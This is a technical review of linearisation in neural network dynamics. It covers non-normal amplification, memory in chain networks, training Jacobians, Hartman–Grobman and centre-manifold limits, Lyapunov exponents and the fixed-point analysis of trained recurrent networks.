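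In continuous time, if dδ/dt = Aδ, movement perpendicular to δ turns it without immediately changing its length, so the symmetric part of A determines how fast the length grows. Bondanelli and Ostojic apply this classical result to leaky networks with a connection matrix W, for which A = W − I. Such a network is stable if every eigenvalue of W has a real part below 1, and some input produces a growing response if and only if the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of W is above 1. A stable network can produce a growing response only if W is non-normal.

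The rule does not carry over to discrete steps. The matrix with rows (0, 1.5) and (0, 0) has a symmetric part with eigenvalues 0.75 and −0.75, but in one step it takes (0, 1) to (1.5, 0). For a layer with J = I + R, the squared length of a unit deviation after the layer is

1 + 2δᵀRδ + ‖Rδ‖².

The symmetric part of R determines the middle term but not the last. In continuous time the last term is negligible because each step is infinitesimal, but a transformer layer takes a full step.

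The extreme case is when R is a quarter-turn, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). The middle term is then 0 and the last is 1, so the layer doubles the squared length of every deviation. But the symmetric part of R is the zero matrix, so an analysis based on the symmetric part shows no effect. Patrawala and colleagues' classification of directions has this limitation, as the previous section explained.

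The symmetric part is also limited in time. Let W = Δuvᵀ, where u and v are perpendicular unit vectors and Δ sets the strength. The network turns activity along v into activity along u, and Bondanelli and Ostojic show that it amplifies some input when Δ is above 2. With Δ = 4 and a push along v, the activity at time t is

e⁻ᵗ(v + 4tu).

The state's length first falls, as expected from the symmetric part for this direction, then rises to 1.52 at about t = 0.93. To find inputs that grow only later, Bondanelli and Ostojic use the singular values of the propagator, the matrix exp(t(W − I)) that takes the initial state to the state at time t. They treat the number of the symmetric part's eigenvalues that exceed 1 as only a lower bound on the number of amplified inputs.

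### Amplification without slowing down

Transient growth lets a network represent an input strongly for a short time and then clear it. In a stable normal network, the response to a brief input can only shrink. A large response to a sustained input requires a slowly decaying mode, which also makes the response slow to fade once the input ends.

Random connections do not improve on this much. If the weights of a large network are independent Gaussian numbers with variance g²/N, where N is the number of units, the eigenvalues of W fill a disc of radius g and those of its symmetric part extend to √2·g. Such a network is non-normal at every g, but Bondanelli and Ostojic conclude that it is both stable and amplifying only when g is between about 0.71 and 1. This range is near the edge of instability, where the network's dynamics are also slow. Within it, the network amplifies many inputs. At g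 = 0.9, about 58 of every 1,000 eigenvalues of the symmetric part exceed 1.

Structured connections avoid the slowdown. In the network with W = Δuvᵀ, increasing Δ strengthens the response while the eigenvalues of W stay at zero. A network can combine several such terms, each turning a different input pattern into a different output pattern, but stronger amplification reduces how many it can have and remain stable. The limit is about N/Δ², where N is the number of units, or about 187 terms for 3,000 units with Δ = 4.

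In 2009, Murphy and Miller described a mechanism of this kind, called balanced amplification, in models of the cortex. Excitatory units raise the activity of the units they connect to, and inhibitory units lower it. In the two-population version that Bondanelli and Ostojic analyse, both populations receive excitation of strength w and inhibition of strength kw, so both rows of W are (w, −kw). With w = 4 and k = 1.1, the eigenvalues of W are 0 and −0.4. Raising excitatory activity slightly and lowering inhibitory activity by the same amount upsets the balance between them, and both populations become much more active until inhibition catches up. Such a push, of size 1, produces a joint response that peaks at 2.6 after 0.84 of a single unit's time constant. No mode decays more slowly than an isolated unit would. *Active filtering*, a review of recurrent circuits in sensory cortex, notes that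 real cortical responses are similarly fast, beginning when a stimulus appears and ending within a few tens of milliseconds of its removal.

### Memory without a slow mode

A network with no eigenvalue near 1 does not necessarily forget quickly. If the output of the 100-unit chain is the sum of all its units, a pulse keeps that output at 1 for 100 steps, although every eigenvalue is zero. *Memory without feedback in a neural network* (2009), by Mark Goldman, shows that activity passing along a chain of network states can store a signal in this way, and that a suitably tuned network can add up its inputs perfectly. These states may be patterns of activity across a recurrent network, so its wiring need not look like a chain.

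Noise sharpens the difference between normal and non-normal networks. In *Memory traces in dynamical systems*, Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008) studied linear networks that receive a signal and have noisy units. They calculated how precisely the present state reveals a signal that arrived k steps earlier, relative to the precision with which it arrived, and summed the results over all k. The total is exactly 1 for a normal network of any size, and at most N for any network of N units.

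The result for normal networks follows from treating each mode separately. After k steps, a mode with eigenvalue λ retains a fraction |λ|²ᵏ of the signal's power. It also accumulates noise, up to 1/(1 − |λ|²) times the noise of a single step. The precision at delay k is therefore |λ|²ᵏ(1 − |λ|²), which sums to 1 over all delays for any |λ| < 1. Moving |λ| closer to 1 spreads the memory over a longer time but makes it less precise at short delays.

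In a chain, the outcome depends on the gain a, the factor by which each connection multiplies the signal's power. At the unit k steps along, the signal has power aᵏ and the accumulated noise has power 1 + a + … + aᵏ. For 100 units, the signal-to-noise ratios add up as follows.

| Power gain per connection | Total memory |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 50.8 |

With a gain above 1, the chain amplifies the signal more than most of the noise, because noise that enters later passes through fewer amplifying connections. Ganguli's lecture slides, *Fisher information, compressed sensing, and the origins of sequence memory*, give the general pattern: the total stays bounded for gains below 1, grows like log N at a gain of 1, and grows in proportion to N above it. *Improved memory in recurrent neural networks with sequential non-normal dynamics* (2019) compares chains to networks with identity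 or random orthogonal connections and finds the same contrast. In a plain chain, the amplified signal disappears abruptly at the end, but adding feedback lets it fade more gradually.

A power gain of 2 at each of 99 connections multiplies the signal's power by about 10³⁰, which no real unit could represent. Ganguli and colleagues show that if units saturate, the total memory cannot exceed the order of √N. A widening chain can reach this limit because it spreads the growing signal over more units instead of making any one of them more active. In their example, a chain of 135 layers and about 9,000 neurons holds a signal for 1.35 seconds if each neuron alone holds it for 10 milliseconds. Non-normality still improves memory a great deal, but by much less than the linear theory predicts.

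Trained networks do not necessarily store information this way. Ichikawa and Kaneko (2021), in *Short-term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, trained a network of 256 units to compare the frequencies of two signals separated by a delay. It stored the first frequency as the size of an oscillation that was still changing when the second signal arrived. When they extended the delay, the oscillation eventually became the same for every frequency and the memory disappeared. The network clearly relied on a transient state, but that state was a slow drift towards a final oscillation and lasted about a dozen times longer than the task needed. This resembles a slow mode more than a chain, so it is not evidence that training produced non-normal amplification.

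### A training run as a single step

Singular values are the natural tool for a map that acts only once, such as a whole training run. In *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, Belrose and Scherlis (2024) treated a network's weights as the state and its complete training as one step, so the Jacobian shows how a small change to the initial weights alters the final ones. They computed it for a 4,810-parameter network with one hidden layer of 64 units, by differentiating through all 25 passes over a dataset of handwritten digits.

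Its singular values include all three classes of direction.

| Singular values | Approximate number | What training does to a small initial change |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1, some by orders of magnitude | 500 | magnifies it |
| Extremely close to 1 | 3,000 | preserves it |
| Below 1 | 750 | partly cancels it |

The boundaries between the groups are gradual, so the rounded counts do not add up to 4,810. For the 3,000 values near 1, which Belrose and Scherlis call the bulk, the input and output directions are nearly identical, so training preserves changes in these directions instead of rotating them. In the magnified group, the cosine between matching input and output directions is above 0.6, which is high for vectors with thousands of coordinates but still allows considerable turning.

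A quadratic loss explains where the classes come from. If its curvature matrix is H and training is continuous gradient descent for a time t, the Jacobian is exp(−Ht). Initial changes shrink along directions with positive curvature, and flat directions have a singular value of exactly 1. Gradient descent with a stable step size never magnifies an initial change on a convex loss, so the 500 large singular values must come from non-convexity.

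To test the linearisation, Belrose and Scherlis perturbed the initial weights and retrained the network. Along a typical bulk direction, where training has the least effect, the change in the final weights matched the linear prediction for perturbations from 0.001 to 1,000. Along the most magnified direction, the prediction failed between 0.1 and 1, and for perturbations above 1 most of the change was perpendicular to the predicted direction.

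Bulk directions also had almost no effect on the trained network's predictions for test digits, though they did affect its predictions for white noise and for digits with inverted colours. This suggests that training barely changes the parameters along these directions because such changes hardly affect the outputs on the training data. In a freshly initialised network, Belrose and Scherlis found about 600 directions that barely affected test-digit predictions, and these overlapped strongly with the bulk. But the bulk has 3,000 directions, five times as many, so this explanation may not cover all of it. The bulk was similar across random initialisations and remained when Belrose and Scherlis shuffled the labels, but it largely vanished when they trained on white noise. Restricting training to bulk directions stopped the network from learning unless the restricted space had about 4,000 dimensions.

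Most singular values were also very close to 1 in a larger test on LeNet-5, an early image-recognition network with 61,706 parameters. The calculation took hundreds of CPU-days and did not include the singular vectors. Without them, the result does not show that training preserves the corresponding directions in LeNet-5, because training could also rotate those directions while keeping the singular values near 1.

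*Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) studies larger weight changes in larger networks. It constructs regions of weight space in which a network's outputs on a given dataset stay constant or nearly so. In networks with three hidden layers trained on handwritten digits, with the activation slopes held fixed, changing only the second or third layer's weights left the outputs unchanged along 16–64% of that layer's dimensions. The loss on that dataset has no gradient for training to follow in these directions, which supports Belrose and Scherlis's explanation of the bulk. One mechanism is that when a unit outputs zero for some inputs, small changes to its incoming weights do not affect its output on those inputs. Lanzillotta and Hofmann did not compute training Jacobians, so their result does not show how much of the bulk this accounts for.

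The magnified directions were harder to describe linearly. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of image classifiers on identical data in an identical order, after slightly changing one member of each pair. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to make the two networks end in different low-loss regions, and loss rose along the straight line between them. A change of the same size had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. A linearised model predicts that the distance between the two networks grows exponentially and in proportion to the initial change. Kwok and colleagues found no exponential growth, and the distances were almost indistinguishable across different sizes of initial change.

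Sensitivity can grow large without growing exponentially. *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics* (2025) defines exponents for how strongly training depends on its starting point, and notes that an exponent of zero or less rules out only exponential growth. For example, a sensitivity that increases as a power of training time has an exponent of zero. Sensitivity also depends on the learning rate. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) shows with a simple non-convex loss that gradient descent becomes chaotic when the learning rate is large enough.

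## How far a local linear description reaches: the theorems

The main theorem behind local linearisation is the Hartman–Grobman theorem, which Philip Hartman and David Grobman proved independently around 1960. It applies to hyperbolic fixed points, which have no eigenvalue on the boundary between growth and decay. That boundary is a magnitude of 1 in discrete time and a real part of 0 in continuous time. Near a hyperbolic fixed point, the nonlinear system and its linearisation are the same system in different coordinates.

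More precisely, let h* be a hyperbolic fixed point of an update rule F, let J be the Jacobian there, and suppose that F and its inverse are both continuously differentiable. Then there is a change of coordinates H, continuous in both directions, such that for every state h near h*

H(F(h)) = J H(h).

Taking a nonlinear step and then changing coordinates gives the same result as changing coordinates and then multiplying by J. The eigenvalues of J therefore determine whether the fixed point is an attractor, a repeller or a saddle. Smith and colleagues cite the theorem as theoretical support for using a trained recurrent network's fixed points to work out what the network does.

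Some networks have no inverse because they send different states to the same state. The rule h′ = h², for example, has a fixed point at 0 with eigenvalue 0. Its linearisation sends every state to 0 in one step, but the rule itself takes 0.1 to 0.01, then 0.0001, and never reaches 0, so no change of coordinates can match the two. The stability result still holds without an inverse, so nearby states converge to a fixed point whenever every eigenvalue there has magnitude below 1.

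### Rates and distances

A change of coordinates that is only continuous can distort distances enough to change rates of decay. Jongeneel (2025), in *A generalized global Hartman-Grobman theorem for asymptotically stable semiflows*, gives the example of dx/dt = −ax and dy/dt = −by, where a and b are positive. For positive x, setting y = x^(b/a) turns the first system into the second. With a = 1 and b = 100, the time constant changes from 1 to 0.01.

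Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Global linearization without hyperbolicity*, prove that for an attracting fixed point in continuous time, a continuous change of coordinates can turn the dynamics into those of any matrix of the same size whose eigenvalues all have negative real parts. Such a change can therefore turn a slow spiral into a fast, straight decay. The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies counting growing and decaying modes, but not reading time constants or rotation frequencies from the eigenvalues.

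Those readings require coordinates that are differentiable in both directions, because these preserve eigenvalues. *On a differentiable linearization theorem of Philip Hartman* (Newhouse, 2015) reviews when such coordinates exist. For an invertible rule whose Jacobian varies smoothly enough, Hartman proved that they exist near any fixed point where every mode decays, and near some saddles, including all hyperbolic saddles in two dimensions.

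Hartman also found a saddle in three dimensions that has no such coordinates. The rule sends (x, y, z) to (ax, b(y + εxz), cz), with a > b > 1 > c > 0, ε ≠ 0 and b = ac. Take a = 4, b = 2 and c = 0.5. The product xz doubles at every step, exactly as fast as the linear rule makes y grow, so the nonlinear contributions accumulate. After k steps the second coordinate is

2ᵏ(y + kεxz),

while the linear prediction is 2ᵏy. The relative error grows in proportion to k. This failure depends on an exact coincidence among the eigenvalues. If b differs from ac at all, a quadratic change of coordinates makes the rule linear.

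Newhouse also points out that the Hartman–Grobman theorem is inadequate for trajectories that leave the neighbourhood of a fixed point and later return, because analysing them often requires estimates of derivatives, which a change of coordinates that is only continuous does not provide.

### The size of the neighbourhood

The theorem gives no size for the neighbourhood in which it holds, but that neighbourhood cannot contain a second fixed point, because a hyperbolic linear system has only one. For the unit h′ = tanh(1.5h), the neighbourhood of 0 therefore cannot include the fixed points at ±0.859.

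*Topological shadowing and the Grobman-Hartman Theorem* (Zgliczyński, 2014) proves a version of the theorem with explicit conditions. It splits the update rule into a hyperbolic linear part and a bounded remainder. If the remainder's derivative is below a threshold everywhere, the equivalence covers the whole space. The threshold shrinks to zero as the magnitude of an eigenvalue of the linear part approaches 1, the boundary between growth and decay.

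For the slow modes that networks use as memory, a linear description can fail even at small distances from the fixed point. For example, the rule h′ = 0.999h + h³ has an eigenvalue of 0.999 at the fixed point 0, so very small deviations decay with a time constant of about 1,000 steps. But the rule has two more fixed points at about ±0.032, and states beyond them move away. A deviation of 0.05 therefore grows, even though the fixed point at 0 is hyperbolic and attracting.

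The neighbourhood can also be much larger than the region where the Jacobian predicts well. Kvalheim and Sontag show that, under mild conditions, linearising coordinates exist over the whole basin of attraction, the set of states that converge to the fixed point. The system dx/dt = x − x³ has an attractor at 1 with eigenvalue −2, and its basin contains every positive x. In the coordinate y = 1/x² − 1, the dynamics are exactly dy/dt = −2y throughout the basin. However, the Jacobian's linear approximation in x is poor far from 1. For a state that starts at x = 0.01, it predicts 0.87 after one unit of time, but the state reaches only 0.027.

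Outside the neighbourhood, a growing mode can saturate, as in the single tanh unit. In *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks*, Jarne (2020) trained tanh networks of 50 units on logical operations and a one-bit memory task. Linearisation around the silent state predicted that modes with sufficiently large eigenvalues would grow exponentially. But the networks' units saturated, and their activity oscillated or settled at a fixed value.

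### Preserved directions and centre manifolds

When an eigenvalue has magnitude exactly 1, the theorem does not apply, and the Jacobian may not determine even whether the fixed point is stable. The rules

h′ = h − h³ and h′ = h + h³

both have a fixed point at 0 with eigenvalue 1, and the linearisation of both is h′ = h, which leaves every state where it is. Starting from 0.1, the first rule brings the state down to 0.058 after 100 steps, and the state continues towards 0. Under the second, the state exceeds 1 after about 53 steps and then grows without limit. The cubic term determines the outcome, and linearisation discards it.

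Smith and colleagues acknowledge that non-hyperbolic fixed points could in theory be a problem for studying trained networks, but report that they have not caused major difficulties in practice. In the networks they trained to remember three bits, each of the eight memories was a fixed point, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. A computed eigenvalue is rarely exactly 1, so the theorem usually applies in principle, but when an eigenvalue is close to 1, the theorem may cover only very small deviations from the fixed point.

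The standard way to analyse an eigenvalue on the boundary is to find a centre manifold, a curve or curved surface that passes through the fixed point and is tangent to the preserved directions. States that start on it stay on it while they remain near the fixed point. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Centre manifold* gives the reduction principle for continuous time and notes that invertible discrete systems have an analogue. Under this principle, the system near the fixed point is equivalent to two independent parts, the dynamics restricted to the centre manifold and linear growth or decay in the remaining directions. If none of the remaining directions grow, the restricted dynamics determine whether the fixed point attracts.

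The centre manifold may curve into the suppressed directions, so ignoring those directions can give the wrong answer. Consider the rule

u′ = u − u³ + uv

v′ = 0.5v + u².

At the origin the eigenvalues are 1 for u and 0.5 for v. Setting v to 0 because it decays leaves u′ = u − u³, which suggests that the origin attracts. But the u² term keeps pushing v away from 0. For small u, v settles near the value that solves v = 0.5v + u², so the centre manifold is approximately v = 2u². Substituting this into the first equation gives

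u′ ≈ u + u³,

and the origin repels.

Finding the curve took second derivatives of the update rule, and finding the motion along it also took a third derivative, but the Jacobian contains only first derivatives. In a perfect line attractor, the centre manifold is the line itself, and the restricted rule is u′ = u at every order. A Jacobian with one eigenvalue of 1 is just as consistent with a point that slowly attracts or repels as with a line attractor. Telling them apart requires evaluating the update rule at other points along the line.

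### Operating points that are not fixed

Sussillo and Barak express their conditions for a useful linearisation, that the Jacobian term exceed both the drift and the second-order term, as two inequalities. Let f(h) be the rate of change of the state and A its Jacobian at the operating point h₀. A deviation δ must then satisfy

‖Aδ‖ > ‖f(h₀)‖

‖Aδ‖ > ½‖δᵀf″(h₀)δ‖,

where f″ contains the second derivatives. For a network that updates in steps, f(h) becomes F(h) − h and A becomes J − I.

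With a single unit, the inequalities set a minimum and a maximum deviation. If the drift is d, the slope is m and the second derivative is c, they become

|d/m| < |δ| < |2m/c|.

For d = 0.001, m = −0.1 and c = 1, the size of the deviation must be between 0.01 and 0.2. If the drift d is 0.02 instead, the lower limit rises to 0.2, the same as the upper limit, so no deviation is valid. In two dimensions, such limits typically produce the ring described earlier.

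The ring is usually uneven, because the Jacobian stretches some directions more than others, and the ring can disappear in a preserved direction. This happens in Sussillo and Barak's example in which two fixed points have just merged and vanished. At the slow point, A has eigenvalue −2 along (1, −1) and 0 along (1, 1), so the Jacobian term is zero for any deviation s(1, 1) and the first inequality fails. The linearisation predicts a constant drift of −a/2 in this direction, but the second-order term adds about −s²/2. With a = 0.02, the second-order term is as large as the drift when s is about 0.14. The inequalities therefore support the linearisation's prediction that states move quickly onto the slow line, but not its prediction of how they move along it.

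Sussillo and Barak checked the second inequality in their sine-wave network, whose trajectories pass far from its fixed points. The Jacobian term was at least twice as large as the second-order term on all 51 trajectories. This helps explain why the eigenvalues matched the frequencies so well, although a second-order term half the size of the Jacobian term is still a substantial correction.

The check also ignores third-order and higher terms. For the unit h′ = tanh(1.5h), the second derivative at 0 is zero, so both inequalities hold for every nonzero deviation. Yet for a deviation of 0.8, the linear prediction was 1.2 and the true next state was 0.834. The inequalities are useful for screening, but it is still necessary to compare the linear prediction directly with the network's true next state.

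### Why eigenvalues do not compose

When the Jacobian changes from step to step, the eigenvalues of the separate Jacobians may not show whether deviations grow over several steps. Let A be the matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0), and B the matrix with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). Both have only zero eigenvalues, and applying either one twice erases every deviation. But the product AB has rows (4, 0) and (0, 0), with an eigenvalue of 4. B takes the deviation (1, 0) to (0, 2), and A takes that to (4, 0), so a network that alternates between the two Jacobians quadruples this deviation every two steps.

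Two matrices that each have a growing mode can also shrink every deviation when applied in turn. For example, if one multiplies the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.1, and the other multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 2, applying both reduces every deviation to a fifth of its size.

The determinant of a product of Jacobians is the product of their determinants, so the determinants at each step are enough to track how volumes of nearby states grow or shrink. But growth in a particular direction depends on the full product of the Jacobians, in order.

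### Lyapunov exponents

Lyapunov exponents extend the idea of a growth rate to a changing sequence of Jacobians. Let J₀, J₁, … be the Jacobians at successive states of a trajectory, and let Tₖ = Jₖ₋₁ … J₁J₀ be their product over k steps. The largest exponent is the long-run value of

(1/k) ln ‖Tₖδ‖

for almost any small starting deviation δ. The complete set of exponents comes from replacing ‖Tₖδ‖ with each singular value of Tₖ in turn. A positive exponent means that neighbouring trajectories separate exponentially on average, and a negative one means that they converge. For the alternating matrices above, the largest exponent is ln 2, or about 0.69, which corresponds to doubling at each step.

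At a fixed point, the Lyapunov exponents are the logarithms of the eigenvalues' magnitudes, or the real parts of the eigenvalues in continuous time. Like eigenvalues, they don't capture transient growth. If a deviation grows thirteenfold before it decays, that growth adds only a constant to the logarithm, and dividing by the number of steps, k, makes the constant negligible as k increases.

Multiplying the Jacobians directly does not work well on a computer. The columns of Tₖ soon all point in nearly the same direction, and *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) notes that the product rapidly becomes ill-conditioned. If two exponents are 0 and −0.5 per step, for example, the corresponding stretching factors differ by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹ after 100 steps, while standard floating-point numbers hold about 16 digits. Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra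 of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, describe the usual solution:

1. Run the network until it settles into its typical behaviour, and choose a set of perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of a matrix Q.
2. Advance the network by one step and multiply Q by the Jacobian at the state it has just left.
3. Factor the result into a new matrix Q with perpendicular unit columns and an upper-triangular matrix R with positive diagonal entries. This is the QR decomposition.
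4. Add the logarithm of each diagonal entry of R to a running total for that column.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, then divide the totals by the number of steps.

The diagonal of R gives how much each direction stretched, and the new Q keeps the vectors from collapsing onto one another. The early steps should not count towards the totals, because Q also takes time to settle. In practice the average covers a finite run. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020), for example, averages estimates from ten input sequences of 100 steps each.

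Engelken and colleagues computed all the Lyapunov exponents of networks with random connections and tanh units. In large networks of this kind, activity dies out when the coupling strength g is below 1 and is chaotic when g is above 1. With 1,000 units, the chaotic activity occupied a set of states whose dimension was less than 10% of the number of units. They used the exponents to calculate this dimension, which is the one at which volumes neither grow nor shrink on average. For example, if the exponents are 0.1, 0 and −0.4, the first two sum to 0.1, which offsets a quarter of the third, so the dimension is 2.25.

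Fluctuating input reduced the largest Lyapunov exponent and the attractor's dimension, and strong enough input eliminated the chaos. A network that is chaotic without input can therefore respond reliably to a signal, so the exponents need to be computed from runs with the inputs of interest.

Training also changed the exponents. After Engelken and colleagues trained a chaotic network of 200 units to produce a sine wave, its largest exponent was zero. Any continuous-time network that has constant input and keeps moving within a limited range has a zero exponent, because a deviation along the direction of motion only shifts the network earlier or later on the same path, so it neither grows nor shrinks on average. The zero therefore does not indicate a memory. Engelken and colleagues also warn that negative exponents describe only infinitesimal deviations. A larger push can move a network to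 a different stable state.

A feedforward network has a fixed number of layers, so there is no long run to average over. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, use the finite version

(1/L) ln σ₁(x),

where σ₁(x) is the largest singular value of the Jacobian through all L hidden layers for the input x. It also works when layers have different widths and their Jacobians, not being square, have no eigenvalues.

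Storm and colleagues trained tanh networks to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. In narrow, deep networks, the exponent was largest along the boundary between the two classes, where a small change in the input has to produce a large change in the output. This peak faded as the layers became wider. Wide networks may be able to separate the classes by mapping inputs into a high-dimensional space, without much stretching at the boundary. In support of this, wide networks with random hidden weights classified the points well when only the output weights were trained, though less accurately than fully trained networks.

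They also tested a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 units that classified handwritten digits with 98.88% accuracy. Errors were more common on test images with larger exponents, and an ensemble of ten networks was less certain about these images. As a series of small changes turned a 9 into a 4, the exponent started low, rose near the boundary and fell again. The product of Jacobians therefore contained information about the task that could not have been found from the eigenvalues of single layers.

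### Piecewise-linear networks

In one common type of network, the linear approximation is exact over a region of finite size. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. In a recurrent network with the rule h′ = ReLU(Wh + b), each unit is active on one side of a flat boundary and inactive on the other. As long as no unit switches, the Jacobian J is the matrix W with the rows of the inactive units set to zero, and

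F(h) = F(h₀) + J(h − h₀)

with no remainder. The same is true of a deep ReLU network in any region where no unit in any layer switches, and its Jacobian there is the product of the layers' Jacobians.

A single unit with the rule h′ = max(0, 1.5h − 0.5) switches at h = 1/3 and has a fixed point at 1 with slope 1.5. The linearisation at 1 correctly takes 0.5 to 0.25. But 0.25 is below the switching point, so the linearisation then gives −0.125, while the true next state is 0. The linear rule stays exact over several steps only if the trajectory stays in one region.

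Regions can be very numerous and very small. If the weight matrix W is invertible, a recurrent network with n units has 2ⁿ regions, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units. The distance from a state h to the boundary of unit i is

|wᵢ · h + bᵢ| / ‖wᵢ‖,

where wᵢ is the unit's row of weights, and the smallest of these distances is how far the state can move in any direction before some unit switches. If the signed distances for 1,000 units were independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the nearest boundary would be only about 0.00125 away on average. For deep ReLU networks with random initial weights, Hanin and Rolnick found in 2019 that the average distance to the nearest boundary is also roughly proportional to 1 divided by the number of neurons.

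The linear approximation can remain useful well beyond the nearest boundary. When one unit in a wide recurrent network switches, only one row of the Jacobian changes, and the error starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance past the boundary. The size of a region therefore shows only where the approximation stops being exact, and finding where it becomes poor requires measuring the error. In a transformer, the attention weights and the normalisation of the residual stream are not piecewise linear, so a full layer is not exactly linear over such regions even if its MLP uses ReLUs.

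Piecewise-linear networks can have complicated long-run dynamics. Engelken and colleagues studied networks of 4,000 inhibitory threshold-linear units driven by a constant input. Above a critical coupling strength, the activity was chaotic, with a positive largest Lyapunov exponent, even though the equations were exactly linear between threshold crossings.

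## Fixed points in trained recurrent networks

The Hartman–Grobman theorem covers one fixed point at a time, but a trained network may have dozens. To work out how the network does its task, researchers find as many of its fixed points as they can, linearise around each one, and check how trajectories move among them. Sussillo and Barak set out this procedure, and most later work follows it.

### The search

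Simulation alone finds only some fixed points. Running a network forwards takes its state to an attractor, and running it backwards takes the state to a repeller, but neither leads to a saddle. Minimising the state's movement, as described earlier, can find all three. Sussillo and Barak minimise

q(h) = ½‖f(h)‖²,

where f(h) is the rate of change of the state, or F(h) − h in a network that updates in steps. The full procedure is as follows.

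1. Run the trained network on its task and pick a random sample of states from its trajectories.
2. Choose an input and hold it constant.
3. Starting from each sampled state, adjust the state to reduce q until it stops falling or drops below a chosen threshold.
4. Discard duplicates, and sort the remaining points into fixed points and slow points by their value of q.
5. Compute the Jacobian at each point, along with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
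6. Compare the modes with the paths that the network takes during the task.

The starting states matter because q can have many minima and each optimisation run finds at most one. Runs that start from states on real trajectories tend to find minima near the states the network visits, but they can miss some.

The choice of input for the fixed-point search depends on the task. If inputs are brief pulses that the network has to store, the relevant fixed points are those with the input off. If a steady input sets which task the network performs, that input has to stay on during the search, because the fixed points may not exist without it.

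The threshold on q sets the speed below which a point counts as slow. A q of 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a speed of about 0.014 per unit of time, and a q of 10⁻¹⁰ to about 0.000014.

### False minima

The search can also stop where the state is still moving. The gradient of q is Aᵀf, where A is the Jacobian of f. At a fixed point the gradient is zero because f is zero, but it is also zero wherever f is nonzero and

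Aᵀf = 0.

The velocity f is then a left eigenvector of the Jacobian with eigenvalue zero (left because the equation contains the transpose of A). The gradient also vanishes if the entire Jacobian is zero, but this is a much stricter condition in a large network, so Sussillo and Barak expect most false minima to be of the first kind.

A one-variable example is dx/dt = 0.01 + x². The state never stops, but q has a minimum at x = 0, where the slope of the right-hand side is zero. The state takes about 29 units of time to go from −1 to 1 and spends about 22 of them within 0.2 of the minimum. Sussillo and Barak call such a place a ghost, because it remains after two fixed points merge and vanish. Over the length of a task, ghosts can matter as much as fixed points. By contrast, dx/dt = 5 + x² also gives q a minimum at 0, but the state passes it at a speed of 5, so this minimum is no use as a memory.

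The search guarantees a zero eigenvalue at a false minimum, because A has one wherever Aᵀf = 0 and f is nonzero, whatever the network has learned. This eigenvalue is therefore not evidence that training created a preserved direction there. The search does not force any eigenvalue to be zero at a true fixed point.

### A memory for three bits

Sussillo and Barak's first trained network had 1,000 units and three input lines, each carrying occasional pulses of +1 or −1. Each of its three outputs had to hold the sign of the last pulse on its corresponding input line and ignore the other two. The network therefore needed 2³ = 8 memory states, one for each combination of signs. Training changed only the output weights, but the outputs fed back into the network, so its recurrent dynamics changed too.

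Sussillo and Barak ran the network through all the switches between memories and searched for fixed points starting from 600 of the states it passed through. They found 26 distinct fixed points.

| Number of fixed points | Growing modes at each | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | one for each memory |
| 16 | 1 | boundaries between memories |
| 2 | 4 | none apparent |

In a network with a 1,000-dimensional state, a saddle point with one growing mode has 999 decaying modes. States approach it from many directions but leave in only two, each leading to a different memory.

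Sussillo and Barak tested whether the network uses its saddles by examining the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) while increasing the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. As the pulse grew, the state came closer to a saddle before falling back to the old memory, until it crossed over to the new one. The saddle therefore marks the threshold for flipping the bit. This is good evidence because it comes from running the full nonlinear network, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary switches, since a full-size pulse may carry the state past the threshold without bringing it close to the saddle.

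The trained network also has redundant saddles, unlike networks that people have designed to store eight patterns. Only 12 pairs of memories differ in a single bit, but the network has 16 saddles, and Sussillo and Barak found more than one saddle between some pairs.

### A sine wave at 51 frequencies

Fixed points can help explain how a network produces a rhythm, even though the network never settles at one. In the sine-wave network described earlier, the fixed point inside each oscillation had a pair of growing modes that rotated at close to the target frequency. Sussillo and Barak found each of these points by keeping on the constant input that specified one of the 51 frequencies.

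The match is impressive because the state circles far from the fixed point. However, the eigenvalues do not give the oscillation's amplitude, which depends on the nonlinearity. For the four slowest frequencies, the search also found a second fixed point, outside the oscillation. Sussillo and Barak chose to set it aside because the central fixed point was consistent with how the network worked at the other 47 frequencies.

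*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses a similar test for networks that switch between rhythms. It checks whether the dominant growing mode falls in the frequency band of the intended rhythm. These networks update in steps, so a mode that turns by θ radians per step has a frequency of θ/2π times the number of steps per second. At 1,000 steps per second, a turn of 0.063 radians corresponds to 10 cycles per second. The method then runs the network for 5,000 steps without input or noise and measures the frequencies in its output. This run matters because an eigenvalue gives the frequency at which an oscillation starts to grow, which can differ from the frequency at which it settles.

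### A moving average from slow points

The third network had 100 units. It received one-second pulses of random size between −1 and 1, spaced 5 to 30 seconds apart, and had to output the average of the last two, so it needed to store two continuous values. A designer might use a plane attractor, a two-dimensional sheet of fixed points with one dimension for each value.

Training produced an approximation to this. Sussillo and Barak found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points, each with two eigenvalues near zero and 98 fast-decaying modes. The search found only two fixed points, an attractor and a saddle. When they ran the network for 1,000 seconds from points on the sheet, these two points shaped how the state drifted. An ordinary trial lasted about 30 seconds, too short for the drift to matter. Adding random noise to the recurrent weights preserved the sheet but made the drift faster.

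They also tried replacing the network with its linearisations around 2,000 slow points. At each moment, the replacement followed the linear rule of the slow point closest to the current state. They simulated each pulse with the full network, then used the replacement for the next 20 seconds. In that time the network has to store the new value as the latest one and move the previous value into the older one's place.

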